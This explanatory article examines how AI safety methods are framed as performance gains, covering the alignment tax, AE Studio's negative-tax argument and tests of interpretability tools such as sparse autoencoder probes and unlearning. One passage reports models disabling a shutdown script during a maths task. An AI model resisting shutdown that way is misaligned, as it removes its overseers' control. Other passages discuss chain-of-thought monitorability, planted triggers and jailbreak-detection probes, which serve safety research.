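# Presenting AI Safety Methods as Performance Gains to Win Publication and Adoption

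## What it means to present a safety method as a performance gain

AI safety research tries to reduce the harm that AI systems might do through error, misuse or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Much of it produces methods for training models, checking their answers or inspecting their internal workings. To persuade reviewers to publish these methods and companies to use them, researchers often justify them by showing that they also make models more capable, more useful or cheaper. This is performance framing. Its defenders see it as a way to get safety methods adopted, and some also see it as a test of whether a method works at all. Its critics fear safetywashing, which means presenting a general gain in capability as progress in safety.

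### Safety properties and capabilities

A capability is something a model can do, such as translate a contract or find a bug in a program. A safety property is the specific feature of a method that should make it reduce risk. A single method can provide both. Before answering a hard question, a current language model typically writes out its reasoning in English, which researchers call a chain of thought. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, describes a scratchpad that helps the model keep track of ideas and helps people interpret the model. The better answers are a capability, and the safety property is that a person can read the reasoning and might notice a plan to cheat.

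Safety and performance don't necessarily improve together. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, performed better but was harder to monitor. OpenAI said Astra was harder to monitor because it writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, a change the company said it had not intended. It disputed a press report that a new technique for raising performance may have made the model's reasoning less transparent.

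Task scores and monitorability also don't always rise together in much smaller models. Monitorability is roughly how much a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning about how it reached its answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the two rose together in mathematics for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, but often moved in opposite directions in other domains. For Qwen3-4B, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in coding. A higher task score is therefore poor evidence of better monitorability, and anyone who cares about monitorability has to measure it separately.

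Some results count as both safety and capability gains, depending on what "alignment" means. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Such a definition leaves room for different meanings, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) show in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Some researchers mean task reliability. They consider a system aligned if it does what people want, and misaligned wherever its output falls short of the most competent output possible, so every gain in competence is by definition a gain in alignment. Other researchers mean takeover avoidance. They consider a system misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects in the real world, which greater competence could make worse.

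People can judge the same result differently depending on what they want from safety work. If a training method reduces hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, someone who wants reliable systems will readily call it alignment work. Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object to the method precisely because it makes the system more competent, unless specific countermeasures come with it.

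### Scores, baselines and three lines of research

Researchers usually state a gain as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The score means little without a baseline, the simpler or existing method they compare the new one with. A method that lifts accuracy from 60% to 65% looks much less impressive if a better-worded prompt alone reaches 66%. The state of the art is the best published score on a benchmark at a given time. Safety researchers also use proxy tasks, which they can measure, to track progress towards a goal that nobody can yet measure directly.

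Researchers have made performance claims for three lines of safety research in particular. One is interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It studies activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split those activations into many parts that people may be able to interpret. Another is steering, which changes the model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the activations.

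Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on the problem that a limited amount of human oversight has to cover a lot of work. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills, in which case more hours of human attention would not be enough.

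Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then ask people to compare alternative answers from it. They train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores to train the first model further.

### The two audiences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Reviewers score each submission and recommend acceptance or rejection. An area chair, who is a more senior researcher, weighs the reviews. At NeurIPS, area chairs and senior area chairs make the initial decisions together.

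Reviewers judge a method largely from what its inventors chose to report. A NeurIPS submission is anonymous, its main text is limited to nine pages, its code is optional, and reviewers need not read the supplementary material. Reviewers are also busy. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of the valid submissions, or about 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision.

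The written review criteria give credit for performance but don't require it. ICML reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and under significance they consider whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice". NeurIPS asks, among other things, whether a submission handles a difficult task "in a better way than previous work". It also lets authors label a paper as a negative result, but sets a high bar for the significance and originality of such papers. ICLR tells reviewers that failing to reach the state of the art is not alone a reason to reject. A safety property can earn credit under any of these criteria if the reviewer considers it significant. ICML also asks about negative societal impact, but that question covers harm the paper might cause, not harm it might prevent.

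A team at an AI company instead decides whether to build a method into a model that the company will train, use or sell. The team can observe far more than a reviewer can, since it can run the method on its own models, count the engineering hours and watch what customers do. The reduction in risk is harder to observe, because the accident that the method should prevent may not have happened yet.

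Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how AI developers choose safety measures. (Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.) In the simple case, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and picks the measures that add the most safety within that limit. Methods that sacrifice less usefulness then lead to more safety. But a company may instead be responding to regulators, the public or its own staff, and pick measures that satisfy them. How easily people can understand a measure, who likes it and whether outsiders can verify it may then matter more than how much usefulness it sacrifices. Redwood Research thinks this second case is plausibly more important. If so, presenting a safety method as a performance gain addresses only some of the factors companies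 consider.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of performance, or the extra development effort or time, that a developer accepts by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano popularised the term. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If aligning a system destroys all its performance, the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

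Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of performance caused by alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who give feedback. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. Most of that cost does not grow with the size of the model.
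- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. Once the team could reuse its code and data, it needed about three. Leike warned that the saving would not last, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* draws a parallel division, asking whether a safe system can compete on performance, on cost and on date.

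Researchers most often measure the performance tax by subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general set of tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) does the same for reasoning ability and counts no tax where the score holds steady or rises. Losses are common enough that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as one that safety training "will inevitably" impose. Among the studies it summarises, Lin and colleagues found that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that larger gains in safety came with larger losses of general ability. But "inevitably" is too strong, since Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises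 scores on several benchmarks.

Subtraction has a practical drawback, which is that three points on a benchmark have no price. Leike therefore prefers to count inference compute, the computing that a model uses when it answers questions rather than when developers train it. Suppose the unaligned model reaches performance Z on some capability and the aligned model falls short. Give the aligned model more compute, for instance by letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, until it also reaches Z. If U is the compute that the unaligned model uses and A is the compute that the aligned model needs, then

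T = 100 × (A − U) / U

and the aligned model carries a T% alignment tax. If it always needs two attempts where the unaligned model needs one, T is 100. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of all tasks and one on the rest, it makes 1.3 attempts on average, so T is 30. (Leike gives 40 for this case, which counts all four attempts as extra although the first would have happened anyway.)

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on inference and the bill rises in proportion to compute. With T = 10, matching the unaligned model's performance costs another $10 million a year. With T = −20, the aligned model reaches the same performance with 20% less compute, saving the company $20 million a year. The second case is a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better or costs less.

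The measure applies to one capability at a time, so a model can have a positive tax on translation and a negative one on following instructions. It also assumes that more compute can make up for the loss, which is false if the aligned model refuses a legitimate request. The most important limit is that T does not measure safety, so a method with T = −20 might reduce risk a great deal or not at all.

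The tolerable tax depends on the setting. Leike argues that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He is much less concerned about a high tax on AI systems that do alignment research, because they do not compete for customers. If such research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

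### What a performance claim can do

Researchers may have different reasons for reporting a performance result for a safety method. Often they want to persuade others to use it. A company that adopts a method for its accuracy also gets the safety property, provided that property survives. OpenAI appealed to performance in this way when it claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance as well as safety. Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. A performance gain is enough to persuade if it is real and the audience wants it.

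A performance gain can also be evidence that a method works. Suppose an interpretability researcher claims to have found the part of a model that handles negation. If changing that part repairs the model's mistakes with negated sentences, the claim has passed a test it could have failed. But if a baseline method that uses no knowledge of the model's workings repairs the mistakes equally well, the gain is only weak evidence for the claim.

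Other researchers claim only that any loss of performance from their method is tolerable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's pretraining data. The method requires no new algorithm and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper presents these as practical advantages, on the grounds that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique that is simple to add and reduces capabilities little. Researchers who make this kind of claim don't need to show a performance gain, but they do need to measure safety separately, because a method that preserves capabilities is still useless if it doesn't improve safety.

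Whether performance framing helps or harms safety depends on two empirical questions, whether it biases what researchers develop and whether adopted versions of a method stay safe. Researchers may abandon a method that makes models safer but slower, or never start work on it, because it has little to offer an audience that rewards scores. The version that a company or the wider field adopts may also differ from the one the inventors proposed. Engineers who adopted a method because it raised accuracy have no particular reason to preserve the feature that was supposed to reduce risk, especially if they find they can get the same accuracy without it.

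## The case for performance framing as a way to get safety methods used

People who defend performance framing as a route to adoption argue that AI companies tend to drop, or never adopt, safety methods that make their models slower or more expensive. A company that uses such methods may lose customers, staff and investment to one that doesn't. On this view, researchers can't rely on companies to care enough about safety, so they should look for methods that a purely commercial developer would choose anyway.

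### Competition and the price of safety

Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument while he was a researcher at OpenAI. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he said competitive pressure is, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem", because a developer can't go slowly and carefully while others rush. But he thought some of the problem, maybe a third, would remain without competition, because people would still want nicer things next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical.

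Christiano also doubted that the first developers of very capable AI would have enough of a lead to be careful. He thought AI that was almost as good would more likely already be widespread, leaving those developers little room to be picky about how they used their own.

Nobody knew how to build AI that was both maximally effective and robustly beneficial, so developers would have to trade one for the other, and competition would push them towards effectiveness. Christiano saw two possible solutions. Developers could agree to build AI that does what people want, or researchers could make enough technical progress to remove the trade-off. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum calls these paying the alignment tax and reducing it. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the algorithms that are easiest to align, or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

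He thought that people's behaviour would affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance, but that behaviour was much harder to change. Increasing technical research by 10% would take very few resources, while an equally large change in behaviour would be an enormous project. So even someone who thinks coordination matters most has a reason to work on reducing the tax.

None of this requires a safety method to improve performance. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, also distinguished whether an AI system is trying to do what people want from how competently it does it. He thought competence might improve with time while alignment remained a separate problem. His argument supports reducing what developers give up to align a system, but it doesn't support treating a gain in competence as a gain in alignment.

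### A tax below zero

AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, took the argument further in its 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax*. AE Studio wants to go beyond a tax of zero, with methods that make a system more capable because of their alignment properties, which would give companies a commercial reason to switch to them. In the best case it can imagine, a technique would be guaranteed to eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI and would improve capabilities so clearly that nobody could compete without it.

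AE Studio doesn't claim that anyone has found such a technique. Its main example is RLHF, which the major companies adopted because it was useful, but AE Studio concedes that RLHF is far from perfect and probably won't scale. It also cites process supervision, based on OpenAI's o1 models, although a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that o1 used it.

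AE Studio is most excited about more speculative ideas. It hopes to build AI systems that predict how their decisions affect others and count other agents' interests among their own. AE Studio expects such systems to be more useful as well as safer, because people prefer to work with systems they can trust.

It also accepts that developers would still face trade-offs. A good technique would shift the whole trade-off curve, letting a developer have more performance and more alignment than before, but the developer could still give up some of that alignment for a little more performance.

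A later essay, AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, makes the case to American policymakers by comparing aligned AI to the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed the plane's lightweight design as impractical, but air forces around the world bought it because it performed better, whether or not they shared its designers' theories. AE Studio expects aligned AI to win customers in the same way, and expects any early extra costs to fall, as they did for precision-guided weapons. The analogy does not always hold, because a company can sometimes keep the performance gain from a safety method and discard the part that made it safe. F-16 buyers could not separate the two in this way, since the plane's light weight was part of what made it agile.

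The same essay lists ten recent papers as examples of alignment bringing a competitive advantage, but they vary a lot in how well they support the claim. Aligner, a small model that corrects another model's answers, supports it directly because it improved harmlessness and honesty along with helpfulness. Three of the others, as AE Studio summarises them, report only better results on mathematics, commonsense questions or planning. These count as alignment if the word means doing tasks reliably, but they don't show that anyone reduced the risk of an AI system pursuing harmful goals. Another found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF best preserved its original abilities for a given amount of alignment. That is good evidence that developers can reduce the alignment tax, but not that alignment makes a model more capable.

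AE Studio has a stake in the conclusion. In the same essay it asks for government support for neglected alignment research, describes its own programme for such research, and says scaling it up requires broader buy-in from government and industry. It also proposes computing credits, grants and preferential contracts for companies that adopt the best alignment methods. A company wouldn't need these incentives to adopt a method that already paid for itself, so the proposal makes sense mainly for methods that still have a positive tax.

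### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

The idea grew partly out of a survey that AE Studio ran in early 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom the company recruited through posts on an online forum. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They gave their own view first, and later what they thought the alignment research community as a whole believed. Two statements concerned capabilities:

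- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." About 70% of respondents disagreed, either somewhat or strongly.
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." About 65% disagreed.

Respondents wrongly predicted that the community would see the two kinds of work as incompatible. A researcher who believes this might avoid a promising method, or play down its performance gains, for fear of what colleagues would think, though the survey didn't test whether this happens.

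One commenter on AE Studio's essay objected that both statements were extreme. "Some probability" could be one in a million, and the advance in capabilities could be any size. "Mutually exclusive" means no overlap at all. A researcher could be very wary of alignment work that speeds up capabilities and still disagree with both.

The objection is sound, and it greatly limits what the survey can show. Most respondents rejected an absolute ban on alignment work that might advance capabilities. Neither statement addressed whether researchers should look for performance gains, or whether such gains help get safety methods adopted. The answers also don't imply enthusiasm for faster progress, since more than 60% of the same researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Berg and colleagues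 suggest that respondents thought capabilities research was already moving too fast for alignment work to speed it up much. That would reconcile the two results, but it is an interpretation.

There are also doubts about the sample. The 2024 essay describes it as over one hundred grant-funded researchers, but AE Studio put the share receiving some form of funding at about 80%, or roughly 100 people, and donated $40 to charity for each of 93 eligible respondents. AE Studio's invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, was open to anyone associated with alignment. One person who abandoned the survey partway through suspected that it attracted junior people less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research had taken part, and that about 75% of respondents had done alignment work for more than a year. This is reasonable evidence that the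 survey reached working researchers, but not that they were representative.

### A simple model of adoption

A toy model with invented numbers shows when a company that adopts a method for its performance will also keep its safety property. The company gives each version of the method a score:

score = g − c + w·s

Here g is the performance gain, c is the cost, s is the safety the version adds, and w is the weight the company gives to safety. The company picks the version with the highest score, or none if every score is below zero.

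A hypothetical method makes a model write out its reasoning, which people then check for signs of trouble. All of the performance gain comes from the written reasoning. The full version checks the reasoning thoroughly and has g = 5, c = 1 and s = 8. A stripped version keeps the written reasoning but cuts most of the checking, so it has g = 5, c = 0.5 and s = 2.

| Weight on safety (w) | Full version | Stripped version | Company picks |
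|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Stripped |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 4.6 | Stripped |
| about 0.083 | 4.67 | 4.67 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 | Full |

A company that gives safety little weight adopts the method and drops most of what made it safe. A larger gain doesn't prevent this. If g were 50 for both versions, the tie would still come at about 0.083, because the gain cancels out when the company compares the two versions.

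The result changes if the gain depends on the safety property. Suppose the checking also catches mistakes that make the model less accurate, so that the stripped version gains only 3. At w = 0 the full version now scores 4 and the stripped version 2.5, so even a company with no interest in safety keeps the checking. The company keeps it whenever removing it would lose more in performance than it saves in cost, which is 0.5 here. So a gain can get a method adopted, but it protects the safety property only if it depends on that property.

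Researchers can also reduce the cost of adding the safety property. If better tools cut the cost of the full version from 1 to 0.6, the weight on safety at which a company is indifferent to choosing it falls from 0.083 to about 0.017, so a company that cares only slightly about safety would choose it. This fits Christiano's aim of reducing the tax and doesn't require a performance gain.

The model supports performance framing in one respect, because a performance gain never leaves the company with less safety than it would have had without the gain, and often leaves it with more. If neither version improved performance, the company would adopt the full version only if w was above 0.125, and would otherwise do nothing. With the gain, it adopts the full version at any w above about 0.083 and the stripped version below that.

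That conclusion assumes that the stripped version still adds some safety and that the extra performance is harmless in itself. The first assumption is false if the remaining checks mainly give people unjustified confidence. Someone who worries that more capable AI is more dangerous would reject the second, and could conclude that adopting the stripped version was worse than adopting nothing.

### The choice of baseline

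Some critics, including Seth Herd in a comment on the 2024 essay, doubt that the tax is negative even in AE Studio's own examples. Herd agreed that researchers can often advance alignment and capabilities together. His example was his own proposal, *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, in which an AI agent thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer could have the agent consider whether the action will work, what it will cost and whether it is ethical. Including the ethical question takes slightly longer than leaving it out, so the tax is small but positive even though the technique serves both purposes.

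Herd still thinks companies may willingly adopt such methods if doing so takes little extra work, because they will build most of the machinery for commercial reasons anyway. *System 2 alignment* argues that reviews developers introduce to improve capabilities and avoid costly mistakes will also serve alignment, with almost no extra development effort.

Herd applied the same reasoning to RLHF. He thought a model would probably become more capable if a company told its raters to reward only helpful answers and ignore harmlessness. AE Studio had compared GPT-4 with GPT-4-base, the model before this training, and found the finished model both more useful and more aligned. But the training teaches a model both to answer questions well and to refuse dangerous requests, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

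Leike's measure of the alignment tax compares the computing that two models need to reach the same performance, so the result depends heavily on which model is the baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a raw model needs ten attempts at a task, a model trained only to be helpful needs one, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless needs 1.05 on average. The harmless model's tax is −89.5% compared with the raw model and +5% compared with the helpful one. A company deciding whether to keep the harmlessness training would care about the 5%.

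In reply, AE Studio distinguished techniques that developers can use for either safety or performance from techniques that inherently improve both. It conceded that the first kind need not have a negative tax, but put RLHF in the second because every major company uses it and it changes far more than a model's willingness to say offensive things. Herd's question was whether the safety part of RLHF is worth using, and this doesn't answer it, because universal adoption shows only that RLHF is worth using as a whole.

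Another commenter asked what else a company could do with the money. If a company can improve capabilities more cheaply in some other way, an alignment method has a positive tax even though it raises performance. In the toy model, an ordinary capability method with a gain of 6, a cost of 0.5 and no safety benefit scores 5.5. A company that can afford only one method would choose it over the full version unless w was above about 0.19. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might turn out to be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That is possible, but it is much harder to show than that a safety method is better than no method at all.

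A more theoretical objection is that alignment should always reduce the performance of systems far more capable than today's, because an agent should achieve less of its own goal if it must also respect somebody else's. AE Studio answered that developers should make other people's interests part of the agent's own goal, so that no outside constraint holds the agent back. It added that other social abilities might depend on the same design. Nobody had built such an agent when AE Studio wrote this, and an agent with broader goals could still lose to one that ignores everyone else.

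### Whether safe AI gains on unsafe AI

Performance gains could also spread to systems that aren't safe. One commenter distinguished two things that people often call the alignment tax. The first is how much harder it is to build safe transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) than dangerous transformative AI. The second is how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average. Alignment work can make AI more useful on average while safe transformative AI remains harder to build than the dangerous kind.

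Suppose dangerous AI takes 100 more units of research and safe AI takes 130. Alignment researchers then discover improvements that everyone can use, which reduce the research needed on either path by 10 units. Their work makes AI more useful, but safe AI is still 30 units behind, and dangerous AI is now only 90 units away, so there is less time to close the gap.

AE Studio agreed that useful alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It wanted techniques that give developers who care only about capability a reason to choose them over approaches that bring similar gains without the safety, and said it was not celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. This narrower position is easier to defend, but few existing methods meet its standard, because developers must be unable to get the same gain without the safety property.

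RLHF shows how hard that is. One critic pointed out that the same method can train a model to remove spam accounts from a social network or to write more persuasive spam. The critic argued that RLHF encourages companies to build more AI by making it more valuable, and that it hides failures alignment researchers need to see. AE Studio replied that companies would push ahead anyway, and that without techniques like RLHF their models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without RLHF. Its safety benefits had almost no downside if companies would have built equally powerful models just as soon without it, but not if its usefulness drew in much of the money and attention.

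Other writers reject a simple division between safety work and capability work. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes judging a technique by how much it speeds up AI development for each unit of alignment benefit, and it classes RLHF as both an alignment technique and a capability technique. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* adds that the same discovery may unlock a safe system or a dangerous one, depending on what other research exists. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* says researchers also have to consider who will receive an idea and what they will do with it. A company that checks its models' reasoning closely might use a more efficient way of producing that reasoning to check more of it, while a company that never checks would only get a better model.

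## The case for measured gains as a test of whether interpretability works

Some interpretability researchers want measured gains because they worry about fooling themselves, a reason that has little to do with adoption. Someone who studies a model's activations can usually find a plausible explanation of what part of the model does, but there is no known correct answer to compare it with, so a measured gain gives them a way to test it.

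Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes this argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He thinks an objective task helps researchers find true insights, because it is very easy to go wrong without one. But a true insight can still be useless, so he also wants the task to track a problem that matters.

### Whose gains count

Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that researchers should judge interpretability tools as an engineer would, by what people can do with them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites him for the point that weak evaluation hinders progress towards practical tools. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in an image classifier that seems to detect dogs. Casper thinks an image that strongly activates the neuron only suggests a hypothesis, and that a stronger response to photographs of dogs is still weak evidence. He would be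 much more impressed if removing the neuron stopped the classifier from recognising dogs and left its other abilities intact.

Casper wanted benchmarks for three uses of interpretability: predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, controlling it by editing its workings, and replacing part of it with something simpler. He and his colleagues built one for the first use. They planted 12 hidden triggers in a network and measured how often each of nine tools helped people pick the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even the better tools helped less than half the time on average.

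In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) of Stanford University is more concerned with the field's reputation. He advises interpretability researchers to deepen their theory, analyse phenomena that people care about, make more concrete improvements to models and diversify away from AI safety. He hopes this will reduce scepticism and attract more of his colleagues to the field. He feels he still has no safety success story to point to. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody did so by analysing its internal workings.

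Potts counts more work as interpretability when he discusses capabilities than when he discusses safety. He credits the field with capability improvements that came from informal analysis of how models behave. He also reports that informal analysis found the causes of GPT-4o's sycophancy, but he doesn't credit the field with that. Under a consistent definition, interpretability has either done more for safety than he allows or less for capabilities.

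*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, ties the test to safety. A researcher first picks a "North Star", meaning a stepping stone towards making artificial general intelligence go well, and then a proxy task on today's models to measure progress towards it. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task might be to discover a goal that other researchers have trained into a current model. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the North Star.

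The team also advises researchers to try simple methods first. Its example is a test in which models sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so nobody had to study its activations.

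Orgad and colleagues propose a broader standard, actionability. Interpretability work is actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide decisions towards goals outside interpretability. They rate such work on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely it specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well evidence supports the action's usefulness. They don't dismiss work that rates low on both, because an early account of how models store facts led others to develop methods for editing those facts.

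In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to define a problem, identify who could act on the findings, propose concrete actions, test those actions, and use realistic models and data. Under the last item, a successful method should beat standard baselines such as prompting, work in other settings, leave unrelated abilities intact and produce explanations that its audience can use. Much of the field falls short, which they partly blame on publication standards. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

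These writers disagree about which gains count. DeepMind's team values a result if it tracks progress towards safe AI. Potts also wants better models, and Orgad and colleagues explicitly count performance as well as safety. One of their success stories involves induction heads, a mechanism that helps models learn from examples in their input. Research on induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model architecture. This suggests that researchers had learned something real about how models work, but not that anyone had made a model safer.

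### What the sparse autoencoder scores measured

Sparse autoencoders show what happened when researchers started to apply such tests. An encoder turns a model's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises as

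L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where x̂ is the reconstruction, ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in z, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Researchers call each entry a latent or a feature, and label it by looking at the text that activates it.

For a long time researchers judged new autoencoder designs mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity, preferring the design with the smaller error at a given level of sparsity. But neither quantity measures whether a feature matches a concept that the model uses, or whether anyone can use the feature. Google DeepMind's team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and found designs with lower error, but later admitted that it didn't know how to interpret the improvement. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable.

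### Probing

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if sparse autoencoders improve understanding, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. They chose probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's activations to detect some property of the text, such as whether a headline ran on a front page. They expected features that stand for single concepts to help most when good training data was scarce.

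They collected 113 datasets and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For the autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those alone. The baselines were five standard methods trained on the raw activations.

Their comparison imitated a practitioner choosing among several tools. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without. This avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

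With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples, or made one class as rare as 5%. Adding autoencoder probes did not improve average performance in either case. For mislabelled data and for text unlike the training data, they compared autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, and again found no advantage.

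Inspecting the features helped explain some of the failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Pruning the less relevant features improved that probe on unfamiliar text but made another probe worse.

The team's own account supports the worry about self-deception. The researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

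Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team tried a task closer to safety, training probes to detect users who were asking a model for something harmful. They tested the probes on kinds of prompts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. They expected a probe built on a few autoencoder features to ignore accidental patterns in that data, and so to work better on the new prompts.

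The opposite happened. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

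The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe. While inspecting autoencoder features, Smith and colleagues found one for question marks that separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless examples included questions. They cleaned the data, which stopped the linear probe from learning the same shortcut. The autoencoder had therefore helped them find a flaw in the data, although Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods too.

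### Unlearning and the right control

Unlearning means removing a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject while leaving its other abilities intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried it in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. One of their two small models, gemma-2b-it, answered 44% correctly, where guessing would score about 25%. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

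They picked features that were active on biology text but rarely on ordinary text. Whenever one of these features became active, they set it to a fixed negative value. Setting it to zero had no effect. With 10 to 20 features, they could make gemma-2-2b-it, the other model, fail a large share of the questions. But the model lost more accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography than it did with RMU, an existing method based on fine-tuning. The autoencoder did better than RMU on one measure, disrupting the model's predictions of ordinary web text less.

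Farrell and colleagues also ran a control that is a better test of understanding than the comparison with RMU. They still used the biology features to decide when to intervene, but changed the activations in a random direction instead of the one the autoencoder had learned. In gemma-2-2b-it this worked much worse, which suggests that the learned directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it the random directions worked just as well, so successful unlearning in that model was no evidence that the learned directions had any special connection to biology.

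A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives an interpretation a 50% chance of being correct, and that a correct one would produce a gain 60% of the time. If a wrong interpretation would produce a gain only 10% of the time, seeing one raises the probability to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%.

A performance gain is strong evidence for an interpretation only if a wrong interpretation would have been unlikely to produce it, and beating the state of the art doesn't guarantee that. If almost any large disturbance would improve performance, and a wrong interpretation would produce a gain 50% of the time, then a gain raises the probability that the interpretation is right only to about 55%.

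### AxBench

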